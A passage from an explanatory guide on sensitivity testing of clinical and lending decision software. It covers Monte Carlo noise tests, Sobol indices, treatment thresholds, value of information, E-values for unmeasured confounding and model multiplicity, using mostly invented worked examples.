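Random sampling, or Monte Carlo simulation, tests combinations of input errors without listing them all. The tester draws a random error for each measurement, adds the errors to the recorded values, runs the software, and notes the score and the recommendation. In 10,000 repetitions with independent, normally distributed errors, the treatment recommendation changes about 29% of the time, and 95% of the scores lie between 8.0% and 14.6%.

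The number of runs needed depends on the precision the tester wants, not on the number of inputs. With 1,000 draws, the estimate of 29% has a margin of about plus or minus three percentage points, and with 10,000, about one. Rare flips are harder to catch. If one draw in 10,000 produces a flip, a test with 1,000 draws has a 90% chance of finding none, whereas a search for flip points might find it directly.

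The result is only as accurate as the distributions assumed for the inputs. *Blood Pressure Variability and Cardiovascular Risk in the PROspective Study of Pravastatin*, a study of older patients, found that the SD of systolic pressure from visit to visit averaged 13.6 mmHg. Using that figure instead of 8 raises the flip rate in the example from 29% to 36%. The larger SD includes real changes in the patients' pressure as well as measurement error, so which figure to use depends on whether the clinic cares about today's pressure or the long-run average.

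A simulation whose random errors average zero also misses systematic errors. *Effect of blood pressure and total cholesterol measurement on risk prediction* compared a single blood pressure reading with a second examination at which people first rested for five minutes. Average blood pressure fell by 6.5 mmHg from 140.5, average cholesterol was 0.21 mmol/L lower, and fewer people counted as being at moderate or high risk. The same two reductions would lower the invented patient's risk to 9.4% and reverse the recommendation. If a clinic never lets patients rest first, its readings are probably too high, and a simulation centred on them will understate how many people the clinic treats unnecessarily. Lenders have a similar problem with stated income, because applicants have a reason to round up but not down.

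Sampling gives an overall flip rate but doesn't show which input causes the flips. The 2019 review found that researchers in medicine, economics and finance often run a random simulation to measure overall uncertainty, then go back to changing one input at a time to rank the inputs. Plotting the simulated scores against each input would give a rough ranking with no extra runs.

### Why added noise does not give the true value

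The reading of 140 already contains an error, and the simulation adds a second one, so the 29% is not the chance that the patient's true risk is below 10%.

To estimate the true pressure, the clinic also needs to know how pressure varies among similar patients. Suppose their true pressures average 130 mmHg with an SD of 15. More of them have a true pressure near 130 than near 150, so a reading of 140 is more likely to be too high than too low. If both distributions are normal, the best estimate of the true pressure is

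130 + [15² / (15² + 8²)] × (140 − 130) = 137.8 mmHg

with an SD of 7.1. Keep cholesterol at 5.0 for simplicity. The chance that the true pressure is below the flip point of 135.1 is then 35%, whereas adding noise to the reading gives 27%. If similar patients instead average 150 mmHg, the best estimate is 142.2 and the chance is only 16%. The reading, the cuff and the software are the same in both cases.

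If the software's developers fitted the formula to single readings from ordinary clinics, the weight of 0.02 already reflects the errors in those readings. Random error in an input usually makes its effect look weaker, so the fitted weight is smaller than it would be for true pressure. A clinician who enters a corrected pressure into this formula corrects for the same error twice. The tester therefore has to find out how the developers measured each input, as well as how the clinic measures it.

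Two statistical methods can correct for measurement error. Regression calibration replaces each reading with the expected true value, as in the calculation above, before fitting the model. Simulation-extrapolation adds extra noise in steps, records how the fitted weights change, and projects the trend back to zero error. *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* (2021) explains how to use both when there are no repeat measurements. The analyst takes a plausible range for the error variance from published studies or experts, applies the correction across that range, and checks how much the conclusions change.

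A noise test is still worth running because it shows how strongly the software reacts to errors of a stated size, and a hospital can use it to compare two products on the same patients. If the recommendation flips in 29% of draws, the result should be reported as the share of draws that flipped under the added errors, not as a 29% chance that the patient is getting the wrong treatment.

### Sobol indices

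If the clinic can afford to improve only one measurement, it needs to know which of the two causes more of the variation. Sobol indices answer this by dividing the variance of the output among the inputs. Let Y be the output and X₁, X₂ and so on the inputs. The first-order index of input i is

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

The inner part, E[Y | Xᵢ], is the average output when input i has a particular value and the other inputs vary. The index measures how much that average moves as Xᵢ changes. For independent inputs, it is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the clinic learned the exact value of Xᵢ. The total index is

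Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | X₋ᵢ)] / Var(Y)

where X₋ᵢ means all the inputs except i. mogp-emulator's *Definition of Term*, part of the documentation for a statistical software package, describes it as the share of uncertainty expected to remain after removing the uncertainty in every other input. The difference between Tᵢ and Sᵢ comes from interactions, where the effect of one input depends on another.

No simulation is necessary for the log-odds in the example. Pressure contributes a variance of (0.02 × 8)² = 0.0256 and cholesterol (0.18 × 0.35)² = 0.0040, so pressure accounts for about 87% of the variance and cholesterol for 13%. One unit of cholesterol has nine times the weight of one unit of pressure, but cholesterol contributes less variance here because the laboratory measures it much more precisely. A weighted sum has no interactions, so the first-order and total indices are the same.

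Most models need an estimate from repeated runs, which works as follows:

1. Draw two independent random tables of inputs, A and B, with N rows each and one column per input.
2. For each input i, make a copy of A and replace column i with the same column from B. Call the copy Aᵢ.
3. Run the model on every row of every table.
4. For each row j, compare the output from A with the output from Aᵢ. Only input i differs between them.

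The total index is then approximately

Tᵢ ≈ Σⱼ [f(A)ⱼ − f(Aᵢ)ⱼ]² / (2N × Var(Y))

*Saltelli Algorithm* credits this approximation to Jansen, who published it in 1999. *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis* (2020) found it among the most accurate available formulas. The tester needs N × (d + 2) runs to estimate both kinds of index for d inputs. If N is 1,000, that is 4,000 runs for the two measurements and 22,000 for a credit score with 20 inputs.

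Those 22,000 runs are far more than the 41 needed for one-at-a-time testing, but software that scores an applicant in a hundredth of a second finishes them in under four minutes. The requirement that the inputs vary independently is harder to meet, because income and debt-to-income ratio are related. Variance-based methods let the tester group related inputs and calculate one index for the group.

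### Counting flips as well as score changes

The clinic acts on the recommendation, so the tester should also calculate the indices for it. Y is then 1 if the software recommends treatment and 0 if it doesn't, and the random errors are the same ones used before.

| Input | Log-odds, first-order | Log-odds, total | Recommendation, first-order | Recommendation, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure | 87% | 87% | 65% | 92% |
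| Cholesterol | 13% | 13% | 8% | 35% |

Cholesterol's total index rises from 13% for the score to 35% for the recommendation. An error in cholesterol often makes no difference by itself, but it can change the recommendation when an error in blood pressure has already moved the patient close to the threshold. This interaction comes entirely from the threshold, because the two errors don't interact in the log-odds. If the clinic bought a perfect blood pressure monitor because pressure explains 87% of the variance in the score, the monitor would remove only 65% of the variance in the recommendation.

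For a yes-or-no output, each squared difference in Jansen's formula is 1 if the recommendation changes between the two runs and 0 otherwise, so the average is the share of pairs in which it changes. In the example, drawing a new pressure error while cholesterol stays the same changes the recommendation in 38% of pairs, and drawing a new cholesterol error while pressure stays the same changes it in 14%. Most clinicians will find these percentages easier to use than shares of variance.

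Flips may not show up at all in measures of average performance. *Bayesian Sequential Modeling of Time-to-Urination for Dynamic ED Triage* (2025) tests an emergency-department model by adding random errors of up to ten minutes to a recorded time. The measure of how well the model ranks patients changed by at most 0.005, and measures of probability error and calibration also barely changed. The paper concludes that its qualitative findings held, but none of these three measures counts patients whose recommendation changed. A fault that lowered every patient's log-odds by 0.1 would leave the ranking unchanged, but the 60-year-old's risk would drop to 9.98% and the software would no longer recommend treatment.

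Wadekar and Reiter combine the decision and the estimate behind it in one measure. It is zero if the decision changes, and otherwise lies between 1 and 2 depending on how much the original and altered prediction intervals overlap. A tester could use it to find recommendations that stay the same but rest on a very different estimate, although a single number makes it harder to see whether the decision or the estimate has changed.

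Felli and Hazen (1998), in *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information*, argued against relying alone on measures of medical decision sensitivity such as the distance to a threshold or the probability that the decision changes. They objected that a changed decision often makes little difference to the patient's expected outcome, so these measures can greatly exaggerate sensitivity. They preferred the expected value of perfect information, which multiplies the chance of a changed decision by the benefit of changing it.

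The example supports them. Among the 29% of draws that flip, the average risk is about 9.1%, less than one percentage point below the threshold. If benefits and harms balance at 10%, treating someone at 9.1% does little harm on average. This reasoning is weaker in lending. A lender expects to gain or lose almost nothing by approving or refusing a loan at its threshold, but the applicant may lose a house over the decision. A lender that weighs flips only by its own expected profit will conclude that they hardly matter, so it should also report the plain flip rate.

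### Slow models and closed models

Recent work on machine learning deals mostly with models that are too slow to run thousands of times, or that the analyst can't run at all. When a model is slow, analysts usually fit a fast approximation of it, called an emulator (or surrogate or metamodel), to a limited number of its runs. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) recommends Sobol indices only when there are enough runs to build an accurate emulator, and gives an example of an emulator built on 1,000 runs. With some kinds of emulator, the analyst can calculate the indices directly, without further sampling. *Sensitivity analysis of image classification models using generalized polynomial chaos* (2025) extends the approach to image classifiers, using an emulator made of polynomials.

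Another measure, which takes less computation, averages the squared slope of the output over the whole range of inputs. According to *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), these derivative-based measures give an upper limit on the total Sobol index if the model is smooth enough. An input with a very low limit does not need to be varied. *Gradient-based Active Learning with Gaussian Processes for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) uses these measures because Sobol indices may need too many runs when a model has many inputs.

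Neither shortcut works very well for flips. The slope of a yes-or-no recommendation is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it doesn't exist, so a derivative-based measure has to use the score. An emulator can be accurate on average and still put the threshold in slightly the wrong place. In the example, an error of 0.1 in the emulated log-odds would be enough to reverse the recommendation. A tester who uses an emulator should run the original software on every case that the emulator places near the threshold.

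The 2026 survey also connects Sobol indices with tools that machine-learning developers already use to explain models. Partial dependence plots show how the average output changes with one input, and SHAP divides a prediction among the inputs. Both can rank inputs over a whole dataset. But they usually describe the score, so, like Sobol indices calculated only for the log-odds, they may not show which inputs change the recommendation.

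Sometimes the analyst has only past records, as when a bank holds a vendor's old credit scores but can't submit test applicants. In *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data*, Vannucci (2026) proposes fitting a machine-learning model to such records and using it to estimate first-order Sobol indices. A second index measures how much worse the predictions become without a given input, across many sets of the other inputs. Vannucci proves that both estimates approach the right values as the amount of data grows. The proof that the second index picks out the relevant inputs assumes that the inputs are independent, which is rarely true of patients or borrowers. Older patients tend to have higher blood pressure, for example, and people with higher incomes tend to have larger mortgages. Records also contain few of the unusual combinations that a tester most wants to try. A bank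 that can get test access from its vendor is better off using it than analyzing old scores.

Clinicians and loan officers who change the inputs themselves usually change one value at a time, so they can also miss recommendations that flip only when two or more inputs change together.

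## Varying assumptions about values, costs and causes

AI recommendations can depend on assumptions that more data of the same kind cannot check, such as how much a patient minds a drug's side effects, or how much a lender with records only from good years will recover from loans that default in the next recession. The same is true of assumptions about causes. If healthier patients were more likely to get a drug, the drug will look better than it is, even with ten times as many records. Software that depends on such assumptions can do well on every new batch of test cases and still recommend the wrong option, so the tester has to vary the assumptions and find the values at which the recommendation changes.

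### Where the treatment threshold comes from

The statin software in the earlier examples recommended treatment at a risk of 10%. In 1975 the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer derived a formula for thresholds of this kind, which Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restate and criticise. Suppose a patient has a disease with probability p, and the doctor must decide without another test. Let B be the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and H the net harm of treating someone who does not. Treatment then brings B with probability p and costs H with probability 1 − p. It is worthwhile if

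p × B > (1 − p) × H

and solving for p gives the treatment threshold:

p = H / (H + B)

The treatment threshold depends only on the ratio of benefit to harm. A threshold of 10% means the benefit is nine times the harm. For a patient who minds the side effects twice as much, H doubles and the threshold rises to 2 / (2 + 9), or 18%. The 60-year-old in the last section had a risk of 10.9%, so the recommendation to treat flips if the benefit is less than 8.2 times the harm. Few patients could say whether the benefit of avoiding a heart attack is eight or nine times the harm of the side effects.

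Pauker and Kassirer later added the option of ordering a test. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds, one below which the doctor should neither test nor treat and one above which the doctor should treat without testing. The pneumonia model in the last section, with its cut-offs at 12% and 64%, has the same structure.

Djulbegovic and colleagues object that doctors often apply the 1975 formula to problems it does not fit. In preventive treatment the "disease" may be the very event the drug is meant to prevent, such as a second blood clot, and the formula then counts the clot twice, in the probability and again in the benefit. They illustrate this with a trial of the anticoagulant rivaroxaban in people who had already had a clot. Over 6 to 12 months, 7.1% of the placebo group had another clot, against 1.3% of those on the drug, a relative reduction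 of 81.2%. They put the extra risk of major bleeding at 4.8 percentage points. The classic approach gives a threshold of 83%, far above anything doctors use. Their own version treats the patient's predisposition as certain and asks how high the risk of another clot must be:

minimum risk = v × extra bleeding risk / relative risk reduction

Here v is how bad the patient considers a bleed compared with a clot.

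| How bad the patient considers a bleed | v | Minimum risk of another clot |
|---|---|---|
| As bad as a clot | 1 | 5.9% |
| Three-quarters as bad, a typical view | 0.75 | 4.4% |
| One twenty-second as bad | 0.045 | 0.3% |

For a patient with a 5% risk of another clot, software that sets v at 1 recommends stopping the drug, while software that sets it at 0.75 recommends continuing. The table ends at v = 1, which represents patients who fear bleeds and clots equally, but some patients fear bleeds more. At the placebo group's risk of 7.1%, the recommendation changes from continuing to stopping once a bleed is considered about 1.2 times as bad as a clot.

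Djulbegovic and colleagues consider their thresholds close to guideline practice. The comparison is loose because the guidelines' risk bands of 3%, 15% and 30% cover five years and the trial covered at most one year. The thresholds also depend as much on the bleeding figure as on the patient's view, and halving that figure would halve every threshold in the table.

Developers can get these values by asking people. Sinclair, Cook and colleagues express the same rule as the largest number of patients one would treat to prevent a single event, which some patients may find easier to think about. In the rivaroxaban case, that number is about 21 for someone who fears bleeds and clots equally. *Using thresholds for judgments on health benefits*, guidance for guideline panels, describes surveying decision makers to set a threshold for each health outcome. A survey can provide a sensible default,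 but the clinician still has to ask patients near the threshold about their own values.

### Decision curves

A hospital that buys risk software will use it on patients with different values, and a decision curve shows whether the software is useful to all of them. At a threshold of 10%, nine unnecessary treatments do as much harm as one correct treatment does good. More generally, each unnecessary treatment cancels p / (1 − p) of a correct one, where p is the threshold. The net benefit is therefore

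correct treatments − unnecessary treatments × p / (1 − p)

Analysts usually divide this by the number of patients and plot the result for a range of thresholds, alongside the net benefit of treating everyone and of treating no one. Treating no one always has a net benefit of zero. The table gives invented figures for 1,000 patients, of whom 100 would have a heart attack or stroke without treatment.

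| Threshold | Patients the software treats | Correct treatments | Net benefit of software | Net benefit of treating everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 780 | 95 | 81.0 | 81.6 |
| 5% | 500 | 88 | 66.3 | 52.6 |
| 10% | 300 | 70 | 44.4 | 0 |
| 20% | 120 | 40 | 20.0 | −125 |

The software does better than both alternatives at thresholds of 5%, 10% and 20%. At 2% it does slightly worse than treating everyone, because five of the 220 patients it leaves untreated would have an event, and that rate of 2.3% is above the threshold. Results can be compared only within a row, because the weight given to an unnecessary treatment relative to a correct one changes with the threshold.

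According to the documentation for the *decisionpanel threshold calculator*, clinicians should work out a threshold from their own estimates of harm and benefit, then read the curve at that point. If the curve looks good only at thresholds no patient would choose, it does not support using the software.

Net benefit is a total for the whole group, so the curve does not show whose recommendation changes. In the example, lowering the threshold from 10% to 5% changes the recommendation for 200 of the 1,000 patients. A hospital needs that number too, because those are the patients whose treatment could change after a conversation about side effects.

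### A loan that depends on one cost

Suppose a loan of 10,000 earns the lender 800 if the borrower repays, and this borrower has a 10% probability of default. (The figures are invented.) The loss rate is the share of the loan that the lender never recovers after a default. The expected profit is

0.9 × 800 − 0.1 × 10,000 × loss rate = 720 − 1,000 × loss rate

The software approves the loan at a loss rate of 60%, where the expected profit is +120, and refuses it at 80%, where the expected profit is −80. The decision changes at 72%.

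Pauker and Kassirer's formula expresses the same result as a threshold probability of default. Lending makes sense below 800 / (800 + loss), which is 11.8% if the lender loses 60% of the loan and 9.1% if it loses 80%. This borrower's 10% probability of default falls between those thresholds, so the decision depends on how much the lender would lose. Even if a better credit model confirmed the 10% more precisely, the lender would still need a better estimate of the loss to decide whether to approve the loan.

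### What it is worth to find out

Research into the loss rate costs money, and the lender can calculate the most it should pay for it. Suppose the lender considers 60% and 80% equally likely. At the average rate of 70%, the loan has an expected profit of 20, so the lender approves it. If the lender could learn the true rate first, it would approve at 60% and earn 120, or refuse at 80% and earn nothing, for an average of 60. Knowing the true rate is therefore worth 60 − 20 = 40 per loan.

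This is the expected value of perfect information, the measure that Felli and Hazen preferred to counting flips. For 5,000 similar loans it is 200,000, the upper limit on a sensible research budget. Real research is worth less because it can be wrong. A study of recoveries with an 80% chance of identifying the right rate would be worth 20 per loan. With only a 60% chance, it would be worth nothing, because even after a finding that the rate was 80%, the expected profit would be zero and the lender would have no reason to refuse.

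The value of information changes with how likely each loss rate is, although the flip point stays at 72%. If the 80% rate has only a 10% chance of being true, perfect information is worth 8 per loan. Its value peaks at 48 when that chance is 60%, where the lender would otherwise be indifferent between approving and refusing. A lender with several doubtful assumptions can make this calculation for each and first investigate the one for which information is worth most.

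### Many uncertain assumptions at once

Health economists face the same problem with far more assumptions. In a probabilistic sensitivity analysis, the analyst draws values for all of them at random, as a tester does for measurement errors, and works out the costs and health effects of each treatment. The usual unit of health is the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which counts a year in full health as one and a year in poor health as less. For each draw, the analyst puts health and cost on one scale:

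net benefit = value of a QALY × QALYs gained − extra cost

A hypothetical drug adds an average of 0.10 QALYs (SD 0.04) and costs an average of 1,600 extra (SD 400). If both distributions are normal and independent, the results are as follows.

| Value placed on a QALY | Average net benefit | Share of draws that favour the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | −600 | 14% |
| 20,000 | +400 | 67% |
| 30,000 | +1,400 | 87% |

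Plotting the last column against the first gives what health economists call a cost-effectiveness acceptability curve.

At 20,000 per QALY, the drug's net benefit is negative in a third of the draws. A health service that had to decide today should still pay for the drug, because the average net benefit is positive. But the variation among the draws affects the case for more research. Perfect information about the drug's effect and cost would be worth about 190 per patient, so for a common disease even an expensive trial could be worth funding.

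The value of a QALY and a patient's attitude to bleeding get separate rows instead of distributions because they are judgements, and no trial will reveal their true levels. An analyst who averaged over all attitudes would produce one recommendation that suits the average patient, and nobody would see that it reverses for the rest.

The distributions usually come from trials. If a trial was biased, for example because patients knew which treatment they were getting, random draws will not reveal the bias, just as they do not reveal a systematic error in blood pressure readings.

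### When the trials may be biased

Panels that write clinical guidelines often have to choose among dozens of treatments that no single trial has compared. Network meta-analysis combines the trials, so it can estimate how A compares with C from trials that compared A with B and others that compared B with C. Panels then commonly use the GRADE framework to rate the quality of the evidence from very low to high. Phillippo, Dias and colleagues (2019), in *Threshold Analysis as an Alternative to GRADE for Assessing Confidence*, argue that panels need to know whether flaws in the evidence could change which treatment ranks first, which the grade doesn't show. Poor evidence may have no influence on the top choice, while a modest flaw in one decisive trial may change it.

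An alternative is to calculate how far the evidence would have to move before the recommendation changed. Caldwell, Ades and colleagues (2016), in *A threshold analysis assessed the credibility of conclusions from network meta-analysis*, did this by changing the data and repeating the analysis until another treatment came first. Phillippo, Dias and colleagues (2017), in *Sensitivity of treatment recommendations to bias in network meta‐analysis*, calculated the threshold algebraically instead. The threshold for a trial is the best treatment's lead over another treatment, divided by how much that lead moves when the trial's result changes by 1. If the lead is 0.3 and it moves by 0.25 for each change of 1, the trial's result has to be wrong by 0.3 / 0.25 = 1.2 before the other treatment overtakes.

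One of their examples comes from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidelines for the National Health Service in England. Its analysis of social anxiety covered 41 treatments and 100 studies, and the most effective treatment was group cognitive behavioural therapy combined with the drug phenelzine. Only five of the 84 comparisons with direct evidence had a threshold below 0.8 standard deviations, which psychologists conventionally consider a large difference. The smallest was 0.46. In all five cases, cognitive therapy, which ranked second, would have replaced the combination as the most effective treatment.

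The method can also test whether a bias shared by a whole group of trials would change a recommendation. Patients know whether they are receiving therapy or are on a waiting list, so trials may exaggerate the effect of psychological treatments. The exaggeration would have to reach 1.54 standard deviations to change the social anxiety recommendation. The panel could dismiss that possibility, because it would mean that most psychological treatments do harm.

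A NICE analysis of drugs that prevent migraine was far more sensitive. It recommended every drug that saved at least half a headache day a month compared with placebo and came within half a day of the best drug. Three drugs qualified. A change of 0.09 days a month, or just over two hours, in the evidence on one other option would have added it to the list. The GRADE ratings bore no relation to how much the evidence could change before the recommendation did. Adding an option matters less than replacing the best treatment, since it only gives patients a fourth choice.

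Errors in two results can combine to change a recommendation. In an analysis of drugs that dissolve blood clots, two of the estimates came from the same trial. If only the second estimate changed, its log odds ratio would have to shift by 5.28, an implausibly large error, before a drug labelled treatment 5 ranked first. If the first estimate also moved by 0.14, a shift of 0.02 in the second was enough. A failure to blind patients could easily distort both estimates, so a panel that tested them separately would misjudge which drug might become the top choice.

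Threshold analysis has since spread beyond NICE's own guidelines. *Using threshold analysis to assess the robustness of public health intervention recommendations* applied it to recommendations for preventing accidents among young children, and found the one on falls robust and the one on poisoning fragile. *Digital and hybrid interventions for subacute and chronic low back pain* uses it in place of GRADE and describes it as the approach NICE recommends for complex networks.

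A panel still has to judge how much bias is plausible. Phillippo and colleagues tried the method with a real guideline group and found that its members could make those judgements. They acknowledge that their two NICE examples rank treatments by effectiveness, while the actual guidelines relied on cost-effectiveness. The algebra extends to simple economic models, but most economic models are too complex for it, so analysts who use them have to repeat the analysis instead.

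### Treatment advice learned from patient records

Treatment effects are harder for software to estimate from hospital records than from trials, because doctors chose the treatments for reasons the records may omit. If doctors operate mainly on fitter patients, surgery will appear to save lives even if it does nothing. Fitness is then a confounder, something that affects both the treatment and the outcome. Software can adjust for confounders that the records contain. The usual validation on held-back records will not reveal bias from an unmeasured confounder, because it is missing from those records too.

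In *An Approach for Combining Clinical Judgment with Machine Learning*, Moler-Zapata, Hutchings and colleagues (2024) compared emergency surgery with antibiotics or later surgery in 24,312 English patients who had appendicitis and at least two long-term illnesses. Doctors could see each patient's physiological state when they chose the treatment, but the database did not include it. The team therefore used an instrumental variable, which is something that influences the treatment and affects the outcome only through the treatment. They chose each hospital's tendency to operate, reasoning that similar patients get different treatment if they happen to arrive at different hospitals.

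On this basis, patients who avoided emergency surgery spent an average of 4.6 more days alive and out of hospital over the next 90 days. The result also depends on the assumption that hospitals which operate less do not provide better care in other ways. The team adjusted for signs of hospital quality and found that the instrument balanced the observed characteristics, but no test can confirm that it balanced unobserved ones. Estimates for subgroups ranged from a gain of 21.2 days to a loss of 10.4, with wide margins of error, and the team did not consider them a strong basis for treating the subgroups differently.

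### How much hidden confounding would flip the advice

Researchers without a credible instrument can still calculate how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be. The most widely known measure is the E-value, which VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, introduced to medical readers. It starts from the risk ratio (RR), which is the risk in one group divided by the risk in the other. Let a be the ratio by which the confounder differs between the groups, and b the ratio by which it multiplies the risk of the outcome. It can then distort the risk ratio by a factor of at most

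a × b / (a + b − 1)

In one study, infants who received only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of a respiratory infection as breastfed infants. The researchers had adjusted for income and education but not for smoking. If smoking quadrupled the risk of death and was twice as common among mothers who used formula, it could inflate the ratio by a factor of at most 4 × 2 / (4 + 2 − 1) = 1.6. The corrected ratio would be at least 3.9 / 1.6, or about 2.4, so under these assumptions smoking could not fully explain the higher risk.

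The E-value avoids having to guess a and b. It sets them equal and asks how large both must be to produce the whole observed ratio. Solving E² / (2E − 1) = RR gives

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For the infants, the E-value is about 7.3, and few confounders are that strong. If the risk ratio is below 1, as it is for a treatment that works, the analyst inverts it first. Suppose software estimates from records that a drug has a risk ratio of 0.70. The inverse is 1.43, which gives an E-value of 2.21. A confounder could erase the effect only if it were related to both the treatment and the outcome by a ratio of at least 2.21.

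The recommendation can change long before the effect disappears, because the drug also has side effects. If treatment is worthwhile only at a risk ratio of 0.85 or below, confounding has to distort the estimate by a factor of only 0.85 / 0.70 = 1.21 to reach that threshold. Substituting 1.21 for RR in the formula gives 1.72. VanderWeele and Ding point out that the method can calculate the confounding needed to move an estimate to any value, and for a treatment recommendation the break-even value is more useful than the point of no effect.

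The break-even value depends on the patient. If the side effects are as bad for a patient as a 1.5 percentage point increase in the risk of the disease, the drug has to lower that risk by at least 1.5 percentage points to be worth taking.

| Risk without treatment | Highest worthwhile risk ratio | Confounding that could flip the advice |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.85 | 1.72 |
| 20% | 0.925 | 1.97 |

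For the patient with a 5% risk, the estimate is already at the break-even value, so the slightest confounding could reverse the recommendation. All three recommendations come from the same software and estimate, but they withstand different amounts of confounding, so a single E-value for the product would be misleading.

The margin is smaller once chance is taken into account. If the 95% confidence interval for the drug runs from 0.58 to 0.84 and the recommendation flips at the break-even value of 0.85, confounding of 1.12 is enough to move the upper limit to that value. The analyst must also check which kind of ratio the software produces, because many models estimate odds ratios. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* advises taking the square root of an odds ratio before calculating the E-value if at least 15% of patients have the outcome. An odds ratio of 0.70 for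 a common outcome therefore has an E-value of about 1.68, rather than the 2.21 calculated without the square root.

### Objections to the E-value

Critics complain that an E-value does not show whether a confounder of that strength exists. VanderWeele and Ding deliberately leave readers to decide what is plausible, and they set no cut-off for a good E-value because a given value means more in a study that has already adjusted for many variables. The confounders that researchers did measure can give readers some help. In the appendicitis data, patients aged 75 or over made up 36% of those who avoided emergency surgery and 16% of those who had it, a ratio of more than two. An unrecorded measure of illness might differ as much between the groups, so an E-value of 1.72 gives little reassurance. *Impact of Integrating Machine Learning in Comparative Effectiveness Research of Oral Anticoagulants*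 reports E-values from 1.75 to 2.70 for its comparisons of blood thinners, which need the same kind of check.

Setting a and b equal also leaves out the other combinations that would flip the advice. In the drug example, a confounder only 1.3 times as common in one group as in the other would have to multiply the risk of the outcome by 4.25 to flip the advice. A confounder less than 1.21 times as common could not flip it, however much it raised the risk. VanderWeele and Ding suggest plotting every sufficient combination, which takes little extra work and gives a clinician much more information.

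The formula gives a worst case, and VanderWeele and Ding accept that a rare confounder would distort the result less. They also agree that the E-value does not cover measurement error, missing data or how patients came to be in the dataset. In *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, VanderWeele and Mathur (2020) concede that if a study lacks data on several important confounders, together these may be strong enough to overcome even a large E-value, and researchers probably should not use its data to answer the question.

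The most serious criticism of the E-value is about how researchers use it. Blum, Tan and Ioannidis examined 87 articles that reported E-values. Only 34 named a specific confounder that the study had missed, and 33 gave an E-value for the estimate but not for the confidence interval. At least a quarter of the studies that dismissed confounding as unlikely to affect their results had an E-value of 1 for the confidence interval, which means the interval already included no effect. Blum and colleagues also suspected that researchers report E-values mainly when the numbers support their conclusions.

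VanderWeele and Mathur accept most of this but reply that the usual alternative is worse. Of 69 comparison papers from the same journals, 52 did not discuss unmeasured confounding. They want journals to require some form of sensitivity analysis, and they ask researchers who use E-values to include the confidence limit, name the likely confounders, and compare the E-value with measured confounders. Their reply is a good defence of checking for confounding but a weaker defence of the E-value itself, since they say they would be just as happy with more thorough methods. A software vendor has the same incentive to publish a large E-value and leave out a small one. A hospital should therefore ask how much confounding would reverse the advice for its own patients, calculated from the confidence limit as well as the estimate.

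## Checking whether equally accurate models recommend the same thing

Even when everyone agrees on the facts of a case, the costs and the causes, a recommendation can depend on which model the developer happened to build. Training a neural network starts from random values, and the number that generates them, called the seed, can change what the finished network recommends even though it has nothing to do with the patient. The recommendation might also have been different if the developer had used a different year's patients, kept one more variable, or divided a hospital stay into four-hour blocks instead of one-hour blocks.

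Model multiplicity occurs when several models are about equally accurate but disagree on individual cases. To detect it, someone has to build the other models and compare their answers on the same cases. Running one model twice on the same case won't reveal it, because a finished risk model, unlike many language models, gives the same answer each time.

### Counting disagreements case by case

The procedure has four steps:

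1. List the choices that could defensibly have gone another way, such as the seed, the sample of patients, the variables and the length of the time blocks.
2. Fit the model again many times with different choices, repeating the whole development process each time.
3. Keep the models whose error rate is within a stated margin of the original model's.
4. Run every remaining model on the same cases and count the recommendations that differ from the original.

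A hospital or bank that buys finished software usually can't do this itself, so it has to ask the developer for the results.

Researchers often call the models that pass step 3 the Rashomon set, after a film whose witnesses give conflicting accounts of a killing. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines the set by errors on test cases. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, use errors on the training data, and advise a margin wide enough that the set probably includes the model that would do best in actual use. They also define two measures of disagreement. If h₀ is the original model, h any other model in the set, and n the number of cases, then

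ambiguity = (1/n) × Σᵢ maxₕ [h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

discrepancy = maxₕ (1/n) × Σᵢ [h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

The square brackets equal 1 if the two models disagree on case i and 0 if they agree. Ambiguity is the share of people whose recommendation would change under at least one other model. Discrepancy is the largest share of people whose recommendation would change if the developer switched to a single other model.

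The invented table shows ten people who all received loans in the past, so the lender knows who repaid. Each of the three models would have made the right decision for seven of them.

| Applicant | Outcome | Original model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repaid | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| 2 | Repaid | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| 3 | Repaid | Refuse | Refuse | Approve |
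| 4 | Defaulted | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| 5 | Repaid | Approve | Refuse | Approve |
| 6 | Defaulted | Refuse | Refuse | Approve |
| 7 | Repaid | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| 8 | Defaulted | Approve | Refuse | Refuse |
| 9 | Repaid | Approve | Approve | Refuse |
| 10 | Repaid | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

Model A disagrees with the original on applicants 5 and 8, and model B disagrees on 3, 6, 8 and 9. The discrepancy is therefore 4 out of 10, or 40%. Five of the 10 applicants have a disputed recommendation, so the ambiguity is 50%.

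Accuracy limits how far two models can disagree. When there are only two options, one of the models must be wrong wherever they differ, so the number of disagreements can't exceed their combined errors. Marx and colleagues write this limit as twice the original model's error rate plus the margin. In the example, the limit is 60%, but the actual discrepancy is lower because the original model and model B both get applicant 10 wrong. A model with an error rate of 2% and a margin of one percentage point could have a discrepancy of at most 5%.

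Some decisions depend on rank instead of a fixed threshold, as when a hospital must choose patients for ten intensive-care beds. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) studies such cases and describes a measure for them, top-k ambiguity, based on whether any model in the set would place a person among the k selected.

### How hard to look for other models

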